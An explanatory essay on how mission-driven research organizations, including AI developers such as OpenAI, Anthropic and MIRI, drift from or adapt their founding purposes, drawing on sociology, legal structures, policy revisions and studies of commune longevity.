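# How mission-driven research organizations keep their original purpose across decades

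## What keeping a purpose means and how organizations lose one

A mission-driven research organization is founded for a purpose other than profit and pursues it mainly through research. Many medical institutes, policy institutes and conservation bodies are of this type, and so are some artificial intelligence laboratories. Anything the staff do to serve that purpose, or mission, is a means. For example, a cancer institute exists to reduce deaths from cancer. Its staff run trials and publish papers, but they could stop doing either without giving up the purpose.

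Over several decades, an organization's staff, its funders and the world around it all change. Since at least 1911, sociologists have been trying to explain why some organizations still do what their founders wanted after these changes and others do not. They began by studying political parties and government agencies.

### Survival and faithfulness

An organization survives if it is still operating. It stays faithful if its decisions and resources still serve the purpose its founders gave it. Some organizations do both, some do only one or the other, and some do neither.

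| | Kept its purpose | Lost or replaced its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Still operating** | Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton | German Social Democratic Party (SPD) |
| **Closed** | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Freedman's Savings Bank, United States |

Two department-store owners paid for the Institute for Advanced Study in 1930 so that scholars could do research without having to teach, and scholars still go there for that. Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD) was founded in the nineteenth century to replace capitalism, and it still contests elections. The encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* gives the classic diagnosis that the SPD's small leading group came to treat the party as an end in itself rather than a means to revolution. The Future of Humanity Institute studied large-scale risks to humanity from 2005 until Oxford University closed it in 2024, after years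 of administrative friction. Its researchers were still working on the same questions when it closed. Congress chartered the Freedman's Savings Bank in 1865 as a safe place for the savings of formerly enslaved people. Its managers later lent deposits to speculators and well-connected borrowers, and the bank failed in 1874.

A funder who cares about the purpose may be right to count the Oxford institute as a success and the SPD as a failure, even though only the SPD survived. An organization can stay true to its purpose by closing, for instance when its work is finished or when the only money available comes from someone who wants different work done.

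### Telling drift from adaptation

Mission drift is a lasting shift of an organization's decisions and resources away from its purpose, without an open decision on the merits by the people entitled to change that purpose. Adaptation is a change in how the organization pursues the same purpose, which the people responsible decide on openly and justify.

Grimes, Williams and Zhao use the term differently in *Anchors Aweigh*. They complained that scholars had defined mission drift poorly, and proposed that it is a break that outsiders see between an organization's actions and its image, meaning what those outsiders take to be central and distinctive about it. This definition works well for studying reputation but badly for judging faithfulness to a purpose, because managers can close a perceived gap by changing either the actions or the image. After heavy criticism of how Facebook had shared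 its users' data, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new mission statement and the company ran an advertising campaign about doing better. Grimes and colleagues count such efforts, including symbolic ones, as "mission work" that can bring image and action back into line. On their definition, a good enough campaign could therefore end the drift, whereas drift defined as a move of decisions and resources ends only when those move back.

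They have a better case when they object that earlier writers treated every departure from past conduct as damage. When circumstances change, an organization that never changes its methods can fail its purpose while looking consistent.

Microfinance shows how hard the two can be to separate. Microfinance lenders set out to make very small loans to poor people. Some economists, whom Grimes and colleagues cite, argue that these lenders drift when they raise the size of their loans, since larger loans go to wealthier clients. A lender's managers might answer that the large loans pay for the small ones. Three questions help to settle it:

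- Who decided? It may have been the board, or whoever else has authority over the purpose. Or nobody decided, and the change built up out of hundreds of separate choices by loan officers.
- Did they decide openly? That means stating what would change, giving the real reason, and telling likely objectors while they could still object.
- Would someone who cared only about the old purpose accept the new means? Such a person would ask whether the lender served more very poor borrowers after the change, or fewer.

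The last question is the easiest for managers to evade, so it helps to turn it into a prediction with a number and a date. If large loans subsidize small ones, the count of small loans should not fall.

A change with good answers to all three questions is an adaptation. Sometimes, though, the right people openly choose a new purpose. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio, paid for much of the work on the vaccine, and in 1958 announced that it would turn to birth defects. This was an open change of purpose rather than drift or adaptation, and donors who disliked it could give their money elsewhere. An organization can also openly change its purpose long after the change has happened in practice. The SPD formally dropped its Marxist programme at a congress in 1959, about half a century after critics first said that its officials had stopped working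 for revolution.

The Young Men's Christian Association is a less certain case. It grew out of a Bible study group that George Williams started for young men in London in 1844. According to *Beware when your organization goes adrift from its core purpose*, an Inquirer Business newspaper column that retells a book by Greer and Horst, the association responded to falling revenue in the 1970s and 1980s by promoting fitness and playing down biblical training. Williams might have accepted a gym as a way to draw young men into Bible classes, but not as a replacement for them. Whether to call the result drift depends on how openly the association's governing bodies made the choice, and a second-hand account is weak evidence of that.

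### How drift happens

Few people set out to abandon a purpose. The older literature describes several ways in which it happens anyway.

Rules can displace the purpose they serve. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard explanation in a 1940 essay, later included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A large organization works only if its staff behave predictably, so managers train them to follow regulations strictly. As a safety margin, managers instil more devotion than the job needs. Staff then become devoted to the rules themselves and stop asking what the rules are for. When a case arises that the drafters didn't foresee, staff apply the rule anyway and defeat its purpose. Promotion by seniority and pensions make this worse because they reward staff for conforming.

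Merton's illustration is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had sailed on an American-flagged ship with an American expedition to a base on land that Americans claimed.

The same process can occur in a research institute. Suppose its managers count published papers because papers once tracked progress on the problem, and keep counting them after the useful work has moved elsewhere. Every employee can then meet the target without advancing the institute's purpose. Merton gave examples to support his argument but did not measure how often this occurs. He also pointed out that shared rules protect junior staff from arbitrary superiors, so an organization cannot escape the problem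 simply by having fewer rules.

Leaders can also come to protect their own positions. Robert Michels (1966), in *Political Parties*, first published in German in 1911, took the SPD as his main case. He had been an active member from 1902 to 1907. Michels argues that ten thousand members cannot meet and debate every question, so they elect delegates. At first they control the delegates closely. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win election, and could not open wage talks without a written authority signed by every member. Some early English unions chose delegates by lot. But the business grows more complicated, and the delegates learn law, finance and procedure while ordinary members are busy at their jobs. The delegates become paid professionals. After some years, both groups know that the members cannot easily replace the delegates.

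A leader in that position can win arguments by threatening to leave. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned because they disagreed with their own rank and file about a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels's famous summary was "Who says organization, says oligarchy", where oligarchy means rule by a few.

A few leaders can control an organization without its purpose drifting, and entrenched founders may guard that purpose better than anyone who might replace them. But such control can lead to drift because the leaders' income and standing come to depend on the organization's survival, so they grow reluctant to risk it even when the purpose calls for risk. Michels thought that this would make any revolutionary party conservative in time. He called it a law, but his evidence, one large party and a collection of anecdotes, is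 too thin to support one. He also conceded that members who cannot do without leaders can at least change them. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) is hostile to Michels but still grants that full-time officials tend to end up dominating large parties. Research organizations may be more exposed than parties were, because most have no voting members and their directors therefore start out with the independence that Michels's officials took years to acquire.

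A third danger comes from outside the organization. Philip Selznick used the term "cooptation" for bringing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policy-making to remove a threat to it. *Philip Selznick* (Betz, 1964) describes the two forms he distinguished. In formal cooptation, the outsiders get a visible role, which helps the public accept the organization's authority as legitimate. In informal cooptation, the organization adjusts to pressure from groups that already hold local power, and those groups gain real influence over it.

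Selznick's example, in a 1949 book, was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. Its managers needed local consent, so they worked through established local institutions under a policy they called "grass roots". They left much of the farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau, a lobby of mostly better-off farmers. By Selznick's account, these partners then drew the agency into resisting other federal farm and conservation programmes and giving up its policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership. The TVA built its dams and survived, but its conservation aims had shifted towards what its partners wanted, and no one had put that shift to the public as a decision. Selznick returned to this theme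 throughout his career, and *Missing in Action* (2015), a chapter on his legacy, highlights his concern with how interest groups deflect an organization's goals. In a research organization, the powerful outsider is usually a large funder or a commercial partner.

Finally, new people replace old ones, and a purpose can fade without anybody changing their mind. Suppose an institute with 50 staff doubles in size every year for three years, reaching 400. If none of the original 50 has left, they make up one employee in eight. If a tenth of those remaining leave each year, about 36 are still there, or 9% of the total. The rest learned the purpose secondhand, and managers may have hired many of them for a skill without considering what they believed. Selznick, quoted by Betz, concluded that the more esoteric an organization's work is, the less it can rely on what newcomers learned elsewhere and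 the more it must teach them itself. Selective exit, in which the people who leave mostly share one view of the purpose, makes the problem worse because it changes the balance of opinion among those who stay.

### Legal forms

Several legal forms can commit an organization to a purpose. They differ in who owns the organization, who appoints the people in charge, and who can go to court if those people depart from that purpose.

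A nonprofit has no owners. It may charge for its work and run a surplus, but it may not pay it out to the people who control the organization. In the United States, a charitable nonprofit must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and the state's attorney general can sue if it does not. Its board members often choose their own successors.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a company that can pay profits to its shareholders. Its directors must by law balance the shareholders' interests against a public benefit written into its charter. Shareholders normally elect the directors, and in Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty.

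A foundation-owned company is an ordinary business in which a foundation with no owners of its own holds a controlling share. The Carlsberg Foundation in Denmark, for example, holds most of the votes in the Carlsberg brewery and spends the dividends it receives mostly on science.

In a trust, trustees hold property or powers for someone else's benefit. A purpose trust has no such beneficiary, and its trustees must use what they hold to advance a stated aim. A purpose trust has held all the voting shares of the clothing company Patagonia since 2022.

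Organizations combine these forms, and in each of them a great deal rests on who fills the seats.

### AI organizations founded for safety

A safety-focused AI organization is one whose founders gave reducing the danger from advanced AI as a main reason for creating it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole. Since a restructuring in 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns part of the company and appoints its directors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, in 2021. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of its directors. Both companies build and sell some of the most capable AI systems in the world, which requires enormous sums from investors.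 They argue that safety-minded developers should be among the leaders.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in California that sells no product. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers started it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the creation of advanced AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky had concluded that such AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute began working on how to make it safe. In 2024 its leaders announced they would put public communication and policy work ahead of technical research because they no longer expected the research to succeed in time. The 2024 change looks like adaptation because the leaders chose it, published their reasons, and kept the aim of avoiding catastrophe.

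### What the evidence can support

MIRI, at 26, is about the oldest AI safety organization, and OpenAI is 11, so nobody can yet observe how such an organization fares over fifty years. The cases are also few and not independent, since Anthropic's founders came out of OpenAI and were reacting to what they had seen there.

Older organizations offer more years to study but bring a different problem, survivorship bias, which is the error of drawing lessons from the survivors alone. Survivors keep archives, commission histories and answer letters, while most failed organizations leave little trace. For example, say that 10 of 100 research institutes last fifty years, and that 8 of those 10 had a strict founding charter, as did 72 of the 90 that closed. The share is 80% in both groups, so the charter made no difference to survival. Someone who studied only the survivors could not discover this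 and might credit the charter. An organization that changes its purpose to attract funding may also live longer than one that refuses to. Drift could then be more common among old organizations than among all those founded at the same time, and the official histories of those that drifted may describe the change as growth.

Researchers can compare communes that failed with those that survived and ask what set them apart. A commune is a voluntary community whose members share property, work and usually a home. People founded hundreds of them, many for an explicit religious or political purpose, and historians recorded when they began and ended, including many that collapsed quickly. The comparison has limits. A commune has no outside investors, its members risk their homes as well as their jobs, and its survival does not prove that it kept its founders' ideals.

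A commons, such as a fishery or a shared pasture, is a resource that many people use, that is hard to restrict, and that each person's use can deplete. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had managed a commons for generations under rules they made themselves, as well as groups that had failed. A research organization's standards pose a similar problem, because each team can gain a little by falling short of them, but this harms everyone who relies on them. Fishers who overfish soon catch less, so they have a reason to keep the rules. But the staff of a research organization that is losing its purpose may feel no loss, and may well be richer if the new direction pays better.

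## Writing the purpose so that a departure from it can be seen

If the staff of a drifting organization feel no loss, someone has to notice the drift by comparing what the organization does with what its founders wrote. That works only if the founders wrote down a purpose the organization could visibly fail at. "Benefiting humanity" is too broad for failure to be easy to see. Curing a particular disease is specific enough, but an organization that exists to do that has nothing left to do once it succeeds.

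### Narrow and broad purposes

President Franklin Roosevelt gave the March of Dimes, then called the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the narrow purpose of fighting polio. In April 1955, a field trial the foundation paid for showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked. Polio cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to about 5,500 in 1957.

The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers during those years. In *The Volunteers* (1957), he argued that the foundation would probably find a new goal rather than close, partly because many volunteers already thought of it as more than a polio charity. It did so in 1958, when it changed its focus to birth defects and arthritis. Donors could easily see the change because the old purpose named a disease.

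A founder can also say in advance what should happen once the purpose is achieved. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money in his will for turning public opinion against slavery. Slavery ended in 1865, and two years later a Massachusetts court redirected the fund to educating freed people. Jackson might well have approved, but judges chose the new purpose because his will didn't specify one.

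A broad purpose avoids this problem but makes a departure harder to see. MIRI has changed its methods several times since 2000. It ran public conferences on advanced AI from 2006 to 2012, then took its present name in 2013 and concentrated on mathematical research. In 2018 its leaders announced that they would keep most new results private by default. In 2020 they reported that their main new line of research had largely failed, and in 2024 they turned to policy and public communication. For much of this time MIRI described its mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. That description fits publishing, secrecy, research and campaigning alike. Outsiders could judge the changes only because MIRI's leaders published their reasons, including the admission of failure.

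MIRI's first reversal, its turn to safety, is harder to classify. It replaced the founding purpose if that purpose was to speed up advanced AI. If the purpose was a good outcome for humanity, and speed was a means to it, the turn was an adaptation. Founders can prevent this sort of argument by writing down which part is the goal and which is the means.

A useful test of a draft is to name a profitable decision that it would forbid. Take an invented laboratory that studies deception by AI systems. "To make AI beneficial" forbids nothing its managers are likely to want. "To build a test for deception in language models" forbids a great deal, but it would be obsolete if AI developers moved to a different kind of system. Something like this would do better:

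> We exist to reduce the harm that AI systems do by deceiving people who rely on them. We will publish what we learn about detecting deception, including results that embarrass our clients. We will not sell methods for hiding deception. If outside testers find for three years in a row that such deception no longer causes serious harm, we will either close or consult our donors before choosing another aim.

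Under this text, the laboratory can change its research methods freely, but if it suppressed a finding to please a client, a former employee could point to the sentence it had violated.

### Rules for changing the text

Even a well-drafted purpose gives little protection if a chief executive can rewrite it quickly and alone. Founders therefore need to decide who may change it, by what majority, after what delay and with what public explanation.

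The legal minimum for changing an organization's purpose varies a good deal. In England and Wales, a charitable company needs a three-quarters vote of its members and the consent of the Charity Commission, the regulator, to change its purposes. Delaware used to require two-thirds of a public benefit corporation's shares to vote for removing its public benefit. In 2020 the legislature cut that to a simple majority, although a company can still set a higher threshold in its charter.

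A required delay matters as much as the required majority, because whoever controls appointments can eventually produce any majority. Suppose a board has nine members, three seats come up each year, and changing the purpose takes six votes at each of two meetings twelve months apart. Someone who gains control of appointments can fill three seats at once and three more a year later. Unless existing members support the change, that person can't win the first vote until the second group is appointed, and the second vote is a year after that, so staff and donors have two years to notice.

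When an organization changes the wording of its purpose, its public explanation should include the old and new wording side by side, the arguments of those who voted against the change, and a result that would show the change was a mistake.

If strict rules prevent leaders from changing a bad text, the leaders may change what they do instead, which is much harder to see. It makes sense to keep the purpose hard to change and let leaders change ordinary plans freely. Standing promises, such as a promise not to train an AI model without certain safeguards, fall in between. A sensible rule would let changes that tighten these promises take effect at once and delay changes that loosen them, perhaps by three months.

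Anthropic can change its main safety policy without such a wait. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic (2026) records in its revision log that it amended a footnote in May 2025 so that its next security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It put safeguards at that level into force the same month. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps it was, but a notice period would have let outsiders argue about it before it took effect.

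Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, the fourth revision in under five months. The log makes the changes easy to follow, and some of them tighten the policy. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers.

### OpenAI's tax filings

American charities describe their mission every year in a public tax return. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the mission descriptions in OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024. He points out that the tax authority can use the description to judge whether an organization still deserves its tax exemption.

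| Return for | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Dropped the wish to build AI "as part of a larger community" and share its plans openly |
| 2020 | Cut "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Undertook to build general-purpose AI itself, where it had spoken of helping the world build safe AI |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaced the whole text with one sentence, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

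Gioino (2026) counts six changes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, but she prints six versions of the statement, which means only five changes. She also reports that "safely" appeared in every earlier filing, but OpenAI added that word only in 2022. Every version before 2024 did mention safe AI.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the latest deletion, and his *Does AI serve society or shareholders* links it to OpenAI becoming a business more focused on profit. In a passage Gioino quotes, he wrote that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. OpenAI explained that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". It has a point, since its 2018 charter already used nearly the same short sentence, and it has separately accepted safety duties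 in agreements with state attorneys general. But the new text on its own fails the test, because it doesn't forbid anything profitable.

The 2024 edit also removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which may be the more revealing deletion. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, but repeated the phrase in four more tax returns. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have noticed the change five years late.

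### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". In February 2025 Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

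Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, the executives who announced the new principles, cited global competition as the reason and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Their post did not mention weapons. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, objected that the company would now probably work on technology that can kill people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses and sought defense partnerships between 2024 and 2026.

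The old pledge limited Google's means rather than stating its purpose, and someone could argue that the change served national security. But the change removed a rule that outsiders could check. A journalist can find out whether a company sells weapons technology, but the company itself decides what oversight counts as "appropriate".

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which more capable models would require stricter safeguards. In the original wording, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures. The promise was never quite absolute. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the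 company could use interim measures if the next level of safeguards was not ready.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, separated what Anthropic planned to do itself from what it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promised to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its own safety, but Anthropic cannot yet make an equally strong case.

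Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in the accompanying post. Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade governments or rivals. Federal politics had turned against regulation. Some of the later safeguards, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic adds in the policy that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

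Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw it as a broken promise, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if the company could not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

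Anthropic was open about what it dropped and why, more so than Google or OpenAI, although it announced the change on the day it took effect. Whether the change serves Anthropic's purpose depends on whether one company pausing alone would make the world safer, and nobody has tested that. But Anthropic also says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If that is right, withdrawing its promise may encourage them to withdraw theirs, which counts against the change.

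The new conditions are also harder to check than the old one. Under the old one, an outsider could at least ask whether a required safeguard existed. To know whether Anthropic must now delay, an outsider would need to know what its competitors are about to build, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not know this itself.

### The November 2026 statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organizers cited the February change to the pause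 commitments and also accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by November 24. The signatories include MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so the number does not show that they agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The text's least convincing claim is that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, since the company published the new policy with a long explanation.

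Anthropic's case rests on what its chief executive calls a race to the top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI. A careful company at the front can attract recruits and customers, which leads rivals to copy what attracted them. He admits that being in front also speeds up the field. He thinks stopping AI development entirely is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

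A month earlier Amodei had argued the point with Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the examples each man gave. Calvin's included the February policy, deals for $500 billion of computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei answered with decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters on biological questions, a delayed model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's examples better, including the bill.

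Neither list can settle the matter, because each man chose his entries afterwards. Anthropic's charter does not help much either. It commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains in the long run, and both sides can claim to defend that.

### A yearly check

An organization can avoid this kind of argument by deciding beforehand what to record. Whoever records it should not report to the chief executive.

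1. In January, list every promise in force, with a date and the evidence that would show whether the organization kept it. In December, mark each one as kept, broken, changed before it came due, or impossible to judge.
2. Work out what share of staff time and spending went to the purpose. For each project, ask whether the organization would still do it if no client paid.
3. Log each decision in which the purpose and income conflicted, whichever won. Write down the expected cost before the decision, and what the organization would have done otherwise.
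4. Publish the results, and have the board answer them in writing.

Parts of this have precedents. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of places where it had fallen short of its policy. For example, one set of tests had finished three days late, and some had left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. That may have been sensible, since rushed tests are worse, but an organization that lists its broken promises should also record when it responded by relaxing one. Anthropic has also committed to a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures, though that review does not cover whether the results were safe.

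Here is the check for the invented deception laboratory, which has grown from 30 people to 60 in two years. Every number is invented.

| | Two years ago | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30 | 60 |
| Staff working on the purpose | 21 (70%) | 27 (45%) |
| Spending | $8 million | $18 million |
| Spending on the purpose | $5.2 million (65%) | $7.2 million (40%) |
| Promises kept | 9 of 10 | 8 of 12 |
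| Income given up for the purpose | $0.5 million | $0.4 million |

The director could truthfully announce that more people than ever are working on the purpose, even though their share of the staff has fallen by 25 percentage points. Counting job titles would miss this drop if 42 of the 60 staff had "safety" in theirs, because that is 70%, the same as before. Counting titles can also suggest a decline that hasn't happened, as when a company dissolves a safety team but its members carry on the same work elsewhere.

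Of the twelve promises, the laboratory kept eight, broke two, changed one before it came due and worded one too vaguely to judge. A manager who counts the changed promise as kept and leaves out the vague one can report nine out of eleven, or 82%. Both broken promises also count equally in that figure, although they differ in kind. In one case, the laboratory published a report three weeks late. In the other, a client persuaded it to hold back a finding for five months, which breaks the second sentence of its statement of purpose.

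The log of costly decisions has three entries. In the first, the laboratory turned down a $2 million contract because the client wanted exclusive rights to a detection method. The table omits this entry because the recorder found that the contract staff were fully booked and could not have done the work. In the second, the laboratory held back a product for two months to fix a flaw, which cost about $0.4 million. In the third, it accepted a $3 million contract that took six researchers off detection work, despite a written objection from its head of research. Without that contract, 33 people, or 55% of the staff, would be working on the laboratory's purpose.

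On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees onto safety and security work, and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise does not prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, but it makes the cost hard to judge from outside. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might just have reached a natural gap between two stages of training. A training schedule dated before the decision would show whether it had. The delay shows that the company will sometimes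 slow down without a binding promise, but outsiders still have no rule to hold it to next time.

Outside ratings reflect the raters' priorities. Mistral, a French developer that came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the method penalizes companies that release their models openly. An organization that uses such a rating should first check that the raters are measuring its own purpose.

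The invented laboratory's director can still make one good argument, that the contracts pay for the research. According to the accounts, the contracts brought in $9 million and cost $8.1 million to carry out, so they contributed $0.9 million, an eighth of what the laboratory spent on its purpose. Donors paid for the rest. The board could give the director until the following December to raise that contribution to $2 million without moving any more researchers, and let the contracts lapse if the contribution falls short.

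## Setting the cost of membership: evidence from communes

A yearly check can show a board that its organization is drifting, but somebody inside has to care enough to correct it. Founders therefore want staff who will serve the purpose even when it requires personal sacrifice, and every applicant will claim to be willing. One way to test that claim is to set a costly requirement for joining, meaning a sacrifice, such as giving up property or a habit, that someone uncommitted would be unwilling to make.

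Many communes imposed such requirements. At Ephrata, a religious commune founded in Pennsylvania in 1732, the brothers and sisters wore rough wool, went barefoot when they could and pulled their own carts. Thies recounts in *The Success of American Communes* that their hallways were 20 inches wide, to remind them that the way to eternal life is narrow.

### What long-lived communes demanded

The American sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied 30 American communes founded between 1780 and 1860. She called a commune successful if it lasted at least 25 years, or about a generation. Nine did and 21 did not. She then searched their records for practices that tie people to a group, which she had first set out in *Commitment and Social Organization* (Kanter, 1968). Her 1972 book sorted them into six mechanisms, which Talking About Organizations' *Commitment and Community* lists:

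- Sacrifice: members give something up in order to belong, such as alcohol, meat or sex.
- Investment: members put in property or labour that they cannot take back if they leave.
- Renunciation: members give up relationships that compete with the group. Hare Krishna converts, for example, must stop keeping company with non-devotees, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Affective Commitment*.
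- Communion: members work, eat and hold ceremonies together until they think of themselves as a single body.
- Mortification: members open their private selves to the group's judgement, for instance by confessing faults or sitting through criticism.
- Transcendence: members submit to something they regard as greater than themselves, usually a doctrine or a leader.

The nine successful communes used more of these mechanisms than the others. But as Bader, Mencken and Parker point out in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006), all nine were also religious, so Kanter's data cannot separate the effect of strict rules from the effect of faith.

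Studies of larger samples also found that religious communes outlasted secular ones. Stephan and Stephan (1973), as reported by Bader and colleagues, examined 143 communes operating between 1776 and 1900. After ten years, 63% of the religious communes still existed, compared with 17% of the secular ones. In 2000 the anthropologist Richard Sosis found a similar gap among 200 nineteenth-century communes.

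For *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Sosis and Bressler examined whether costly requirements explained how long communes lasted. They recorded what 83 communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, had required of their members. The religious communes made more than twice as many costly demands, and the religious communes that demanded more lasted longer. Among the secular communes, demanding more made no clear difference, which casts doubt on whether the method would work in a research organization, which is also secular.

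### From ten years to twenty-five

Kanter and the Stephans measured survival over different periods. Converting the Stephans' figures into an annual dissolution rate, the chance that a commune that exists at the start of a year ends during it, makes the results comparable. If this rate, *d*, is the same every year, the share of communes that survive *t* years is (1 − *d*)^*t*.

| | Religious | Secular |
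|---|---|---|
| Alive after 10 years (observed) | 63% | 17% |
| Dissolution rate | 4.5% a year | 16.2% a year |
| The same, as a continuous rate | 4.6% a year | 17.7% a year |
| Alive after 25 years (calculated) | 32% | 1% |

The continuous rate treats communes as closing at any moment instead of once a year, and equals −ln(0.63)/10 for the religious ones. With either the continuous or the yearly rate, about one secular commune in a hundred would pass Kanter's test. *Does It Pay To Pray?* (Ruffle and Sosis, 2003) says, in summarizing Sosis's result from 2000, that religious communes were two to four times more likely to survive each year. This can't be literally true if secular communes survived 84% of their years, but it fits well as a ratio of dissolution rates, since the secular rate is about 3.6 times the religious one.

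The calculation's weak point is that it assumes a constant rate. Kitts (2009), in *Paradise Lost*, analysed American communes from 1609 to 1965 and found that their risk of folding changed with age. Young communes became less likely to fold as they matured, while old ones declined through a separate process.

Even if no commune ever changed, the average dissolution rate would fall as the communes most likely to dissolve dropped out. Suppose that 75 of 100 secular communes have a 40% chance of dissolving each year and the other 25 have a 4% chance. After ten years 17 are left, as the Stephans found, but nearly all of them are from the lower-risk group. After 25 years nine are left, compared with one if all 100 had shared the same constant rate that left 17 after ten years. A founder who has kept an organization going for ten years should therefore not assume that it still faces the risks of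 its first year.

### Why a sacrifice might help a group

*Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) uses the economics of clubs to explain how a group can gain by making its members worse off. The value of belonging to a commune or a congregation depends on how much the other members put in, so each member is tempted to free ride, enjoying what the others produce without contributing a fair share. If enough people do this, the committed members get little in return and leave.

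A ban on alcohol or a strange dress code reduces free riding in two ways, even when the rule is useless in itself. It keeps out people who intended to contribute little, because membership isn't worth the sacrifice to them. It also makes life outside the group less rewarding for those who join, so they put more of their time into the group.

It is hard to tell from real communes whether this is right, because their members may like austerity. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, therefore tested the idea on 120 students who shared no doctrine and did not know who was in their group. Each student had ten tokens and belonged to a group of four. A token paid one experimental dollar to a student who kept it, or 40 cents to each of the four members if it was given to the group. Each student earned $10 if everyone kept all their tokens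 and $16 if everyone gave them all, but a student who kept all ten while the other three gave all of theirs earned $22.

In a second version of the game, the students could choose to reduce the value of each token they kept by 5 to 45 cents. Nobody received the lost money. The experimenters grouped students who had chosen similar losses and applied each group's average loss to all its members. Keeping a token still paid more than giving it away, but the difference could shrink from 60 cents to 15.

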